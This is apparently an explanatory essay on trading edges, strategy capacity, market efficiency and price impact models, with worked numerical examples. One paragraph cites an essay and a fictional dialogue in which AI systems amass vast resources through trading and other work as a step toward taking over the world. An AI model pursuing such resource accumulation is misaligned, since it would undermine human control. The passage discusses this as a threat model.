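# How much money can better prediction extract from financial markets?

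## What is a trading edge, and why might it run out?

A trader in a financial market makes money by buying an asset for less than it turns out to be worth, or by selling it for more. The asset may be a share in a company, a bond, a currency, or a derivative, which is a contract whose value depends on the price of one of these. Prices move as people react to news and revise their opinions, and anyone who forecasts those moves better than other traders can profit. This is the main business of many hedge funds, which are private funds that invest for institutions and wealthy people and have wide freedom in what they trade. How much they earn depends on how good their forecasts are and how much capital they can trade on a forecast before it stops being profitable. A method that doubles a small account in a year may earn almost no return on a very large one.

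### From a forecast to a profit

Suppose a share costs $100 today and a trader has good reason to expect a price of $101 tomorrow. The trader buys the share today and sells it tomorrow. Buying and selling each cost 20 cents in trading costs, so the trader expects to keep 60 cents of the $1 gain. A trader's *edge* is the return they expect on a position from better prediction, before trading costs. Here the edge is 1%. If the trader had correctly forecast a price of $100.30 instead, the trade would have lost 10 cents after costs.

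Some of those costs are commissions, and some go to the *market maker*, a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell and earns the difference between its two prices. The yearly total depends on *turnover*, which is how much of a portfolio the trader buys and sells in a given period. Someone who repeats the trade above with all their money on each of the roughly 252 trading days in a year pays 0.4% each time, which adds up to about 100% of their capital. Using short-lived forecasts requires frequent trading, so the forecasts must be good enough to earn back these higher costs.

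"Expect" here means "on average". The share might be equally likely to end the day at $103 or at $99, in which case the trader loses money half the time and needs many such trades before the average shows. The usual way to compare the average gain with this variation is the *Sharpe ratio*, named after the economist William Sharpe. *The Sharpe Ratio* (Gundersen, 2022) defines it as the average return above the riskless rate (roughly what a safe government bond pays) divided by the standard deviation, or volatility, of that excess return. A strategy that beats the riskless rate by an average of 0.05% a day, with daily volatility of 1%, has a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.05. Multiplying by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a yearly ratio of about 0.8, though this shortcut only works if one day's return doesn't help predict the next.

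We can use the same arithmetic to estimate how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Gundersen notes that the Sharpe ratio is, up to a scaling factor, the t-statistic that statisticians use to judge whether an average differs from zero. Researchers often ask for a t-statistic of about 2. Our strategy, with its yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.8, would need more than six years of daily results to reach that level, and by then the market may have changed.

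An investor who holds the whole market can profit from a general rise in share prices without forecasting anything, so a measure of trading edge should exclude that gain. *Alpha* is the return beyond what an investor would earn for bearing the same market risks. If a fund returns 12% in a year when a passive portfolio with the same risks returns 9%, its alpha is 3%.

### Being right with borrowed money

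A trader with a small but reliable edge will be tempted to use *leverage*, which means holding positions larger than their own capital by borrowing or using derivatives. If the trader can borrow at the riskless rate, doubling the position doubles both the expected excess return and the volatility, so the Sharpe ratio doesn't change. But a smaller adverse price move is then enough to wipe out the trader's capital.

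*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives an example from when Germany used the mark (DM). Two futures contracts are for delivery of the same German government bonds on the same date, but one trades in London at DM240,000 and the other in Frankfurt at DM245,000. A trader who buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one makes DM5,000 once the two prices meet, as they must by the delivery date. The exchanges require only DM6,500 in deposits, so the two contracts are together worth about 75 times the deposits.

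Suppose that the Frankfurt price first climbs to DM250,000. The forecast is still right and the trade is now more attractive, but the Frankfurt exchange requires DM5,000 in cash immediately. A trader who can't raise the cash has to close the position at a loss. If the money belongs to outside investors, they may see only the loss, conclude that the trader is no good and withdraw their funds when the opportunity is at its best. Shleifer and Vishny assume that the contracts are identical, which makes this an easy case. Most real trades are harder because they have no date on which the prices must meet.

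So a forecast can be right and still be too risky to back with much money. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, goes further and attributes trading fortunes to a trade's size, time horizon and leverage rather than to being right. That may overstate the point, because no amount of leverage makes a forecast with no edge profitable on average, but it is a fair warning against inferring a trader's wealth from the quality of their predictions.

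### The efficient market hypothesis

Why should anyone sell for $100 a share that will probably fetch $101 tomorrow? If the evidence for $101 were widely known, buyers would already have bid the price up to nearly that. This is the intuition behind the *efficient market hypothesis*, the claim that prices already reflect available information, so that nobody can use it to earn alpha. The standard statement is Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, which sorts the claim into three forms by what "available information" includes:

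- In the **weak form**, prices reflect the history of past prices. Studying charts earns no alpha. (The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, also counts past trading volume.)
- In the **semi-strong form**, prices reflect everything public, such as earnings announcements. Reading the news earns no alpha either, because the price has moved by the time a reader can act.
- In the **strong form**, prices reflect private information too. Even a company director who trades on unpublished results gains nothing.

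Fama expressed the idea mathematically as a "fair game". If the market is efficient with respect to some body of information, tomorrow's price will on average equal the price expected from that information, including a normal reward for risk. Every trading system based on that information will then average zero excess profit. Fama called this an extreme null hypothesis and did not expect it to be literally true. He used the three forms to find out at what level of information it fails. In 1970, he saw no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and limited evidence against the strong form.

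The hypothesis is hard to test because "a normal reward for risk" depends on a theory of what return a given risk should earn. If a strategy beats that benchmark, either the market is inefficient or the theory is wrong. Berk (2007) argues in *A Critique of the Efficient Market Hypothesis* that this makes most versions of the claim untestable. Berk also points out that anyone with a method that works has every reason to hide it, because rivals who learned it would compete the profit away. Researchers who look for profitable strategies will therefore tend to find ones that no longer work, along with patterns that only ever worked by chance.

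Berk opens with an old joke in which a finance professor tells a student not to bother picking up a $100 bill on the pavement, because a real one would already be gone. Berk asks classes of about a hundred students whether anyone has ever found $100 in the street, and usually one or two have. Trading edges also seem to be uncommon but real, and to go mostly to whoever finds them first, though we can't tell from the joke how many there are.

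### Percentages and dollars

A fund that makes 60% on $10 million earns $6 million, while a fund that makes 5% on $1 billion earns $50 million. Newspapers tend to report the percentage return, which is the right number for a client choosing where to put a small sum. Profit in dollars is the better measure of how much money prediction can extract from markets.

Berk thinks that dollars are also a better measure of skill than percentage returns. Clients put money into a fund that does well, the fund gets bigger, and its percentage return falls until new clients do no better there than elsewhere. A very able manager can therefore earn investors a mediocre return, and the manager's ability shows up in the total fees collected. Berk takes the high pay of fund managers as evidence that money-making strategies exist. That inference seems hasty, since clients can also overpay for luck, but his argument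 about percentage returns doesn't depend on it.

Why does the return sink? Go back to the $100 share, and suppose that investors trade $100 million of it on a normal day. A trader's volume as a share of all trading in an asset over the same period is the *participation rate*, and higher rates cost more, because large orders push the price. Marco Vangelisti of the investment firm GMO used a simple rule for this: 0.2% in commission plus 0.3% for every 10% of average daily volume that one trades (Vangelisti (2006), in *The Capacity of an Equity Strategy*, meant it for shares in emerging markets). Apply the rule once to the purchase and once to the sale:

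- With $1 million, the trader keeps 0.54%, or $5,400.
- With $5 million, the trader keeps 0.30%, or $15,000.
- With $8 million, the trader keeps 0.12%, or $9,600.
- With $10 million, costs eat the entire edge and the trader keeps nothing.

The forecast is equally good in all four cases. As capital grows, the percentage return falls from the start, while the dollar profit rises until capital reaches $5 million and then falls. That $5 million is the strategy's *capacity*, the amount of capital at which total dollar profit stops rising. Each dollar still earns 0.3% on average at that point, but adding another would make the whole position more expensive to buy and sell. The extra trading costs on the first $5 million would cancel what the added dollar earns.

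The definition goes back to Perold and Salomon's *The Right Amount of Assets Under Management* (1991). Assets under management are the money a fund invests for its clients or owners. Vangelisti calls Perold and Salomon's peak the "wealth maximizing" capacity. It is larger than the "threshold" capacity, beyond which a fund misses the return it promised, and smaller than the "terminal" capacity, where costs cancel out all the alpha.

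To quantify them, Vangelisti repeatedly simulated one emerging-markets strategy over the period 1993 to 2004, changing only the amount of money invested. The last column below is calculated from the simulated results by subtraction.

| Assets | Alpha after costs | Earned per year | Turnover per year | Added by the last $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9.42% | $94 million | 120% | $94 million |
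| $5 billion | 7.69% | $385 million | 85% | $66 million |
| $10 billion | 6.63% | $663 million | 69% | $50 million |
| $20 billion | 5.24% | $1,048 million | 55% | $33 million |

When the strategy's capital grew twentyfold, its dollar earnings grew only elevenfold. Its return fell below the 5% target at around $22 billion of capital, and its dollar earnings peaked near $50 billion of capital. Trading costs rose only from 1.68% of assets a year to 2.62%, which accounts for less than a quarter of the lost alpha. The rest was lost because the portfolio program, which took costs into account, skipped good trades that had become too expensive at that size and held a portfolio closer to the overall market. A large fund's reported trading costs can therefore be modest even when its size greatly reduces its returns.

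These are backtests, and Vangelisti warned that real strategies nearly always do worse than their simulations. Capacity in that paper is a range that changes with the market and the assumed costs, and a strategy with higher turnover would have less capacity. The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than the $50 billion figure. It also helps explain why the owners of Medallion, the most successful trading fund on record, keep it small.

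### What uses an edge up

Three things limit how much a good forecast can earn. The first is *market impact*, the price move caused by one's own trading, which raises the price of later purchases and lowers the price of later sales. The second is *alpha decay*, the shrinking of a strategy's alpha over time as other people learn the same thing and trade on it or as the market changes. The third is that the people on the other side of the trades can lose only so much. They may be less able forecasters or *noise traders*, who trade for reasons other than information about value, such as needing cash or following a hunch. Till argues in *The Capacity Implications of the Search for Alpha* that if hedge funds as a group live off market inefficiencies, other investors have to supply those inefficiencies, which naturally caps the industry's size.

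The question now also interests people who think about advanced AI, some of whom expect a system that predicts better than humans to fund itself by trading. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AI copies with skills like those of highly paid scientists, engineers and quantitative traders, and thinks it quite possible that they would quickly amass huge resources. The AI character in *Potential Bottlenecks to Taking Over the World*, a fictional dialogue, calls the stock market "not that inefficient" and plans to make its trillions mainly from software, media and call-centre work. The dialogue's author says they were trying out an assumption. One reader objected that a good AI might make 2% a day. At that rate, $1 million becomes about $147 million in a year and more than $3 trillion in three. Another reader replied that only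 so many underpriced shares are for sale, and that the AI's own buying would drive the price up to the value it had predicted.

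## Who loses the money that better-informed traders win?

Every owner of a share benefits equally from its dividends and any rise in its price, whatever they know. Anything a better forecaster earns on top of that has to come out of somebody else's return.

### The arithmetic of active management

*The Arithmetic of Active Management* (Sharpe, 1991) defines passive investors as those who hold every security in a market in proportion to each security's total value, and all other investors as active.

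Suppose the market returns 8% in a year. Every passive investor earns 8% before costs. The market's return is a weighted average of what passive and active investors earn, so the average active dollar must also earn 8%. A skilled group with a tenth of the active money might make 17%, but then the other nine tenths average 7%. Since active investors also spend more on research and trading, their average dollar earns less than the passive dollar after costs. This would still be true if every active investor became twice as good at forecasting.

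Sharpe's active group includes amateurs with a few favourite shares as well as hedge funds. Professionals as a group can therefore beat the market, but only if the amateurs are, as Sharpe puts it, "foolish enough" to pay for it through worse returns.

Sharpe's argument has a gap, which Pedersen (2018) sets out in detail in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*. Passive investors have to trade too, because companies issue new shares, buy back old ones, and join or leave the indexes that passive funds track. An investor who bought the entire US stock market in 1926 and then stopped trading would have owned only about 60% of it ten years later. Sharpe mentioned in a footnote that active managers may gain when passive ones trade, but people who quote his result usually leave that out.

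Passive funds, for example, can lose money to informed investors on new issues. Suppose a passive fund asks for the same fraction of every new issue, while informed investors ask for a lot of the underpriced ones and avoid the overpriced ones. The fund gets all the overpriced shares it asked for but only some of the underpriced ones, and has to buy the rest after their price has jumped. Pedersen puts the average underpricing of new US issues at 10–20% and new listings at 1.2% of the market a year. Multiplying 1.2% by 15%, the midpoint of that range, gives informed investors a gain of about 0.18% of the market's value a year.

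Index changes also cost passive investors money. Pedersen cites Petajisto's estimate that shares joining the S&P 500 rose by 8.8% on average between the announcement and the day they joined, and that the whole effect costs the index at least 0.21–0.28% a year. On $10 trillion of index money, 0.25% would be $25 billion a year for traders to share, though this amount grows with passive investment rather than with anyone's forecasting ability.

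Pedersen discloses that he is a principal at AQR, a firm that sells active management. In the paper, he concludes only that active managers as a group can add some value before fees, and that their fees may well exceed that value.

Pedersen also considers what would happen if everyone were passive. Nobody would check what a new company was worth, so almost anyone could sell shares at almost any price, until enough of these companies failed and investors pulled out. Somebody therefore has to research companies, and they will only do it if they are paid.

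### Why prices can't reveal everything

The standard argument for this comes from *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980). In its model, traders can learn part of a risky asset's return by paying a cost *c* for research, but nobody can predict the rest. All traders start out alike, and each decides whether to pay. Those who don't can still watch the price, which tends to rise when informed traders have good news and buy.

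Suppose the price reveals everything that the informed traders know. A trader who stops paying for research then trades just as well as before and saves *c*, so every informed trader stops. But then the price reflects no research, and anyone who pays *c* can predict better than the market. Somebody will pay if *c* isn't too high, so the market has no equilibrium.

The model solves the problem by adding noise. The supply of the asset varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or just that the asset is scarce that day. Traders who watch the price learn only some of what informed traders know. More traders buy research until the informed, after paying for it, do no better than the uninformed. Grossman and Stiglitz call this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

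They also work out how much the price reveals. Let ρ be the correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return. Let *a* measure how much traders dislike risk, and let *n* be the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. When some traders pay and others don't,

ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

If *n* is 1 and *a* times *c* is 0.05, then ρ² is about 0.89. Halving the cost of research raises it to about 0.95, which leaves less for informed traders to exploit. The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula because more noise makes research more profitable, and in this model the additional informed traders this attracts exactly offset the noise.

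As informed traders' knowledge approaches perfection, they respond to it so strongly that even a few of them reveal nearly all of it through the price. The fraction of traders who pay for research falls towards zero, and so does the amount of trading.

This explains why markets can't be perfectly efficient, but it doesn't imply large profits, because the gain from being informed only just covers the cost of research. To do better, a trader needs cheaper or better research than other people's. Berk notes that this advantage could come from processing information better as well as from having information that others lack.

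### What perfect knowledge is worth

The traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. This simplification is reasonable for a small trader, but not for someone who knows exactly what a share is worth and wants to buy as much as possible. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) analyses the second kind of trader. Kyle calls them an insider, but the mathematics is the same for someone who worked out the value from public data.

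The simplest version has one asset and one round of trading:

- The asset's true value *v* follows a normal distribution with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. Only the informed trader sees *v*, and then chooses an order of *x* shares.
- Noise traders submit a random total order *u* with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. A negative order is a sale.
- A market maker sees the total order, y = x + u, but not who sent which part of it. Competition with other market makers forces it to set the price at its best estimate of *v*, so it breaks even on average.

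If the total order is large and positive, the informed trader is probably buying, so *v* is probably high and the market maker should charge more. Let's guess that the price rises in proportion to the order, p = p₀ + λy, and check that this works. Here λ is how much each extra share moves the price.

The informed trader doesn't see *u* but knows that it averages zero. They therefore expect to pay p₀ + λx per share and to make

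(v − p₀ − λx) · x

The informed trader's expected profit is zero if they buy nothing, and also if they buy (v − p₀)/λ shares, because their buying pushes the price up to *v*. The most profitable order is halfway between the two, x = β(v − p₀), where β = 1/(2λ).

Given that behaviour, the market maker's best estimate of *v* rises with the total order at the rate

λ = Cov(v, y) / Var(y) = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

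Solving the two equations together gives β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ), so the guess was consistent. The trader's expected profit for a given *v* is (v − p₀)²/(4λ). The average value of (v − p₀)² is σᵥ², so the expected profit before the trader learns *v* is

**σᵥ² / (4λ) = ½ σᵥσᵤ**

For example, if a share has p₀ = $100 and σᵥ = $2, and noise orders have a standard deviation of 50,000 shares, then each 1,000 shares move the price by 2 cents. If the trader learns that the share is worth $103, they buy 75,000 shares at an expected price of $101.50 and expect to make $112,500. If they bought 150,000 shares, they would expect to make nothing. The trader's expected profit, averaged over all possible values of the share, is $50,000.

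The noise traders lose that $50,000, which equals their average loss, λσᵤ². The market maker can't rule out that an informed trader is behind any order, so noise traders on average pay more than a share is worth when they buy and get less than it is worth when they sell. Their orders also hide the informed trader's. Without them, the market maker could infer *v* from the total order, and the informed trader would make no profit.

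The trader in this example knows the future value of the share perfectly, but even with $10 billion would buy only 75,000 shares, for about $7.6 million. To earn more, they need other people to trade more. If noise orders double in size, each share traded moves the price half as much, so the informed trader doubles their order and their profit. *Strategic trade models of asymmetric information*, a set of university lecture notes, concludes that an insider will make more money in a widely held, frequently traded share.

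### How much a better forecast adds

Real traders don't know *v*. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, extend the model to a trader who sees *v* plus some random error. If *r* is the correlation between this forecast and the true value, their formula for expected profit amounts to

r · ½ σᵥσᵤ

The trader can use only the part of *v* that they can forecast. That part has standard deviation rσᵥ, which replaces σᵥ in Kyle's result.

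With the share above, a forecast with r = 0.1, which explains only 1% of the variance in the share's value, earns $5,000 on average. A forecast with r = 0.5 earns $25,000, and perfect foresight (r = 1) earns $50,000. So perfect foresight earns only ten times as much as the forecast with r = 0.1, and a trader who already has r = 0.5 can at most double their profit by predicting better.

This result assumes that the market maker knows how good the trader is. A market maker who believes that r = 0.1 moves the price by only 0.2 cents per 1,000 shares. If the trader secretly began predicting perfectly and the market maker didn't adjust, the trader's average profit under the same equations would be $500,000, a hundred times what they earned before and ten times the supposed maximum. Noise traders would still lose only $5,000, so the market maker would lose the other $495,000. This presumably wouldn't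 last, because the trader's typical order would be ten times the size of the noise traders' and the market maker would be losing money fast. But an unnoticed, sudden improvement could briefly be worth much more than the formula suggests.

### When several traders know the same thing

Now suppose that *N* traders all know *v* and don't coordinate. Each one limits their order to protect their own price, but ignores the harm that it does to the others' prices. Together they buy too much, just as competing firms produce more than a monopolist would. Dridi and Germain give their joint profit as

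σᵥσᵤ · √N / (N + 1)

One perfectly informed trader makes half of σᵥσᵤ, as before. Ten such traders together make 0.287 of σᵥσᵤ, and a hundred together make 0.099 of it, about a fifth of what one makes alone.

If the traders make different mistakes, competition reduces their profits less. The table uses the same share, with σᵥσᵤ equal to $100,000, and compares traders who all know *v* with traders whose forecasts each have r = 0.1 and independent errors. The figures are calculated from Dridi and Germain's general formula.

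| Number of traders | Joint profit if all know *v* | Profit each | Joint profit with separate weak forecasts | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $28,748 | $2,875 | $15,131 | $1,513 |
| 100 | $9,901 | $99 | $33,445 | $334 |

A hundred mediocre forecasters with independent errors together make over three times as much as a hundred perfect forecasters. Each has different information, so they compete less with each other. The mediocre forecasters' joint profit peaks at about $35,000 with 199 traders and then falls. None of these groups makes more than the $50,000 that one perfect forecaster would make alone.

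Grossman and Stiglitz's point about research costs also applies here. If anyone can learn *v* by spending $2,875, about ten traders will do so, and their research will cost as much as they jointly win from noise traders. If the cost falls to $99, about a hundred will do so, which reduces noise traders' total losses, and therefore the informed traders' joint winnings before research costs, by almost two thirds.

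### What the model leaves out

The version above allows only one round of trading. Kyle also lets the informed trader split their order across many rounds during the day, while the total amount of noise trading stays the same. As trading becomes continuous, the expected profit doubles to σᵥσᵤ, or $100,000 for our share. The trader buys the first shares cheaply and pays more only for later ones, instead of a single price for all of them. By the end of the day, the price has reached *v*, so the trader can make no further profit.

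This patience is harder to sustain when informed traders compete. Dridi and Germain cite work by Holden and Subrahmanyam showing that information gets into the price faster when there are more of them. Patience also depends on the deadline. In *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation*, nobody knows when the value will become public, so the trader has no reason to use up their advantage by a particular date, and it is unclear whether the price ever fully catches up with the value.

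If the game instead repeats with fresh news every day, a trader who learns the new value each morning and trades once a day makes $50,000 a day on average, or $12.6 million over 252 trading days. Reinvesting the profit doesn't make it compound, because the best order depends on σᵥ and σᵤ and not on the trader's wealth.

They can also add up across assets. A thousand shares like this one, with unrelated values and separate noise traders, would yield $12.6 billion a year to someone who knew everything. These numbers are invented, so they aren't an estimate of how much money is really available, but they show that the total can be very large even when each trade is limited.

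Perhaps the biggest simplification is that noise traders keep trading the same amount however much they lose. Dow and Gorton (2006), in *Noise Traders*, describe them as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised, which is a reason not to treat σᵤ as known. Pedersen's real candidates include pension funds that hedge their liabilities, central banks that intervene in currency markets, people who need cash, and naive investors who buy glamorous shares. Some of them may accept losses to get something they want more, and so may keep trading for decades. Individual investors, whose losses researchers can measure directly, might learn or give up, and if noise trading halves, the informed trader's profit halves too.

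The model also assumes that everyone behaves optimally and understands how everyone else behaves. *Market force, ecology, and evolution* drops this assumption and treats profits as flows of money between trading strategies, much as ecologists model species that compete with or eat each other. In Farmer's model, the losers may be following a systematic strategy of their own. For example, trend followers, who buy what has recently risen, create price patterns that other traders can exploit. Farmer roughly estimates that markets take years to decades to become efficient, which would leave much more time to profit than the single day in Kyle's model.

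Kyle's price rule makes price impact proportional to order size. In real markets, the impact of a large order grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of its size, so the point at which a trader should stop buying differs from the one in Kyle's model.

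## How does a large position eat into its own profit?

The market maker in Kyle's model fills an order of any size at a single price. On a real exchange, a buyer faces an *order book*, a list of standing offers to buy or sell a certain number of shares at a given price. Suppose a share trades at about $100, and people are offering to sell 2,000 shares at $100.01, 3,000 at $100.02 and a few thousand more at each cent above that. Someone who wants 200 shares pays $100.01 for each. Someone who wants 500,000 shares at once uses up all the offers near $100 and pays far more for the last shares than for the first.

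Large traders therefore split an intended purchase, called a *metaorder*, into smaller *child orders*, which they may spread over hours or days. New offers appear between child orders, but on average at slightly higher prices. In *Market impact in a latent order book*, Lemhadri (2018) attributes this rise both to the mechanical effect of each child order and to other traders, who may buy first if they guess that a big buyer is at work. Without this pressure on prices, Lemhadri notes, every trading strategy would be "infinitely scalable".

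### The square-root law

How far does the price drift? Researchers have found that a simple formula fits most markets well:

**I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)**

- I is the average price move from the start of the metaorder to its end, as a percentage of the price.
- σ is the asset's daily volatility.
- Q is the size of the metaorder.
- V is the total amount of the asset that everyone trades in a day, in the same units as Q.
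- Y is a constant, usually not far from 1, which researchers estimate from data.

For a share with $1 billion of daily volume and 2% daily volatility, and with Y set to 1, the square-root law predicts that buying $1 million moves the price by about 0.06%, $10 million by 0.2%, and $100 million by about 0.63%. An order a hundred times larger therefore has ten times the impact. In Kyle's model it would have a hundred times the impact, so the square-root law predicts less impact for large orders and more for small ones.

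The time taken to trade doesn't appear in the formula. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, compare two orders of the same size, one executed at 0.1% of market volume and the other at 1%. The first takes ten times as long, but both have essentially the same impact. Lemhadri adds that how a trader schedules an order does make some difference in real data, so the law is only a good first approximation.

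Our $10 million order moves the price by 0.2% on average, but on a typical day the price moves by around 2% for other reasons. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2019), in *Impact is not just volatility*, point out that an investor can't see impact in a single trade because the random moves are so much larger. Over thousands of trades the random moves average out and the impact remains, so a firm that trades every day has to account for it, even though a one-off investor can mostly ignore it.

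### How good is the evidence?

Measuring impact requires knowing which trades belong to the same metaorder, and exchanges don't usually publish that. Most of the early studies therefore used private records from individual funds, which might not be typical. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, instead used the complete order records of the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019, with codes that let them follow each trading account. They treated a run of purchases or of sales by one account as a metaorder. Then they estimated the exponent, which is 0.5 if impact grows with the square root of the metaorder's size and 1 if it grows in proportion to size.

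The exponent averaged 0.489 over 2,299 measurements, or 0.500 after correcting for a small bias in the method. (Sato and Kanazawa counted a stock twice if it was liquid both before and after a 2015 system upgrade.) The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.071. When they simulated markets in which the exponent was exactly 0.5, the standard deviation was still 0.062, so most of the variation between stocks is probably measurement noise. They also estimated the exponent separately for each of 1,293 active traders, and the average was 0.493, so the exponent seems to depend little on who is trading.

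This is strong evidence for one exchange, and less complete data from other markets agree with it. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2023) reports an exponent of 0.48 in about 190,000 futures orders placed by Capital Fund Management, a trading firm in Paris. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) reports that a square root fitted 178 days of Nasdaq order data for Apple shares better than a straight line or a logarithm, although Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous trades belonged together. Lemhadri cites similar results for options, and for data from before 2004 and after 2007.

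Skilled traders buy shares that are about to rise anyway, so some of their apparent impact on the price may just be the forecast coming true. Hey and colleagues address this well for their own data. The firm's forecasts typically take much longer than a day to pay off, while its orders took two and a half hours on average, so little of the forecast gain should arrive during the trade itself.

Researchers agree much less about Y than about the exponent. Sato and Kanazawa's average is 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. Vasaikar's estimate for Apple is 0.69, or 0.34 after a bias correction. Some of this disagreement must come from different definitions of a metaorder, but it matters a lot for capacity.

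### Why a square root?

There is no settled explanation. One popular idea is that most people who would sell at a higher price post their offers only when the price gets close. Suppose this hidden supply is zero at the current price and grows in proportion to the distance from it. The total supply within a distance I then grows as I², so someone who buys Q shares pushes the price up in proportion to √Q. According to Bouchaud and colleagues, however, the full model behaves like this only when the metaorder is a large part of all trading. At ordinary participation rates, it implies that the faster of the two orders they compare should have about 3.2 times the impact of the slower one, and data show no such gap.

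Bonart's *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) starts instead from the fact that price changes are nearly unpredictable. If other traders keep them that way, each investor's impact must build up like a random walk, whose typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that this gives the typical size of the impact but not its average direction. For the argument to explain the direction too, other traders would have to recognise which anonymous orders come from the same investor. If they do this by learning the pattern in an investor's steady stream of orders, an isolated order shouldn't follow the square-root law, which doesn't seem to match the data.

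Pohl, Ristig and colleagues (2017), in *The amazing power of dimensional analysis*, derive the square-root law by assuming that impact depends only on order size, price, volume and volatility, and that a company's mix of debt and equity makes no real difference. The square root is then the only formula that gives the same answer whether money is measured in dollars or yen, and time in days or hours. This result depends on the choice of variables, because many other formulas become possible if they add a fifth, the cost of preparing the order.

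Two older models look wrong because they tied the exponent to the distribution of order sizes in each stock, and Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship. In the simulations of *Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026), the law broke down only when traders stopped splitting their orders or when new offers stopped replacing those already taken. If the simulations are right, we shouldn't expect the law to hold for someone who trades too much or too fast for the offers to be replaced.

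### From impact to capacity

The average cost of impact when buying is less than I, the price move at the end of the metaorder, because the first shares are cheaper. Bouchaud and colleagues report that the price move also grows as the square root of the amount bought while the order is under way, so a steady buyer pays an average of two thirds of I above the starting price. Selling later costs another two thirds of I if the impact of buying has faded by then. For simplicity, the calculations below charge I once on the whole position, which is between the cost of buying alone and the cost of a full round trip.

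If the edge is α, the expected profit in dollars is

**αQ − YσQ^1.5/√V**

The gain grows in proportion to Q and the cost grows faster. Profit peaks where one more dollar of position adds as much cost as gain:

α = 1.5 × Yσ√(Q/V)

Solving for Q gives the strategy's capacity for this trade:

**Q\* = V × (2α / 3Yσ)²**

At this size, impact is two thirds of α, so the trader keeps one third of the edge and earns αQ\*/3. If impact were linear, a trader who chose the most profitable size would lose only half of the edge, as in Kyle's one-round model. Hey and colleagues get the same two fractions from a more realistic model in which impact fades over time.

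For the share with $1 billion of daily volume and 2% daily volatility, with Y = 1, the results are:

| Edge | Capacity | Share of daily volume | Profit per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | 0.1% | $370 |
| 0.2% | $4.4 million | 0.4% | $3,000 |
| 0.5% | $28 million | 2.8% | $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11% | $370,000 |

An edge five times as large supports a position 25 times as large, and the trader earns five times as much on each dollar of it. Peak profit is therefore 125 times as large. In general it grows with the cube of the edge:

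peak profit = (4/27) × Vα³ / (Y²σ²)

Better prediction greatly raises the maximum possible profit. Doubling the edge multiplies that profit by eight, whereas doubling the market's trading volume only doubles it.

Profit seems to grow faster with r here than in the version of Kyle's model, where it grew only in proportion to r because the market maker knew how good the trader was. This formula keeps Y fixed, which seems reasonable for one anonymous trader among many, but less so for a trader whose orders become a large and reliably profitable part of the market.

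In the 1990s Farmer, who worked at the trading firm Prediction Company, described a similar peak in his ecological model of markets. He called the amount of capital that maximises a strategy's profit its *carrying capacity*, the ecologists' term for the population that a habitat can support. His model has linear price impact, so as capital grows, the percentage return falls in a straight line and total profit follows an upside-down parabola. A trader who understands this stops adding capital at the peak, which leaves half of the price pattern in place, while one who keeps reinvesting profits eventually eliminates both the pattern and the profit.

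### Where the formula stops being trustworthy

The largest position in the table is at the edge of the range where the evidence supports the square-root law. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million orders by US institutional investors and found that the law held relatively well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume. Below that range, impact was closer to proportional to size. Above it, impact levelled off or even fell, but the authors think it likely that investors bought more on days when the price happened to be falling, which hid the impact of their purchases.

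Orders that are both large and rushed may move the price much more than the formula suggests. Bucci and colleagues (2019) warn that if hidden supply has no time to appear, impact can grow more than proportionally to order size, or the price can run away.

This makes it hard to estimate what near-perfect prediction would be worth. If daily returns follow a normal distribution with 2% volatility, someone who knew each day's return in advance would have an average edge of about 1.6%. Under the formula, the best position would then be 28% of the day's volume, well beyond the range where anyone has confirmed the law. The cube rule is most reliable for modest edges, and we shouldn't extrapolate it to extraordinary ones.

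Uncertainty about Y matters even for small edges, because capacity is proportional to 1/Y². For the 0.2% edge, capacity is $4.4 million if Y is 1, about $38 million if it is 0.34 and about $2 million if it is 1.5. Capacity and peak profit also depend on the convention for average cost. Charging only for the purchase would make both 2.25 times as large, and charging for a full round trip would cut both by 44%. The formula is therefore useful mainly for estimating orders of magnitude and comparing strategies.

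Other people's orders also affect a trader's profit. Bucci and colleagues' 2018 study compared two ways of combining orders in the same share on the same day, either adding up their separate impacts or adding up the orders and taking the square root of the total. The second fitted better, which makes sense because the orders are anonymous. Suppose ten traders independently discover our 0.2% edge and each buys $4.4 million of the share, allowing only for the impact of their own order. Each would have made $3,000 trading alone, but together they move the price by 0.42% and each loses nearly $10,000.

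It is much safer to trade too little than too much. Someone who believes their edge is 50% larger than it really is will trade 2.25 times the right amount, and the price impact of their trades will cost them all of their profit. If they believe it is twice as large as it is, they will lose four times what they could have made. But someone who underestimates their edge by half will still make half of the maximum profit. Farmer, writing from experience, says that it is easy to be wrong by a factor of two about expected profitability.

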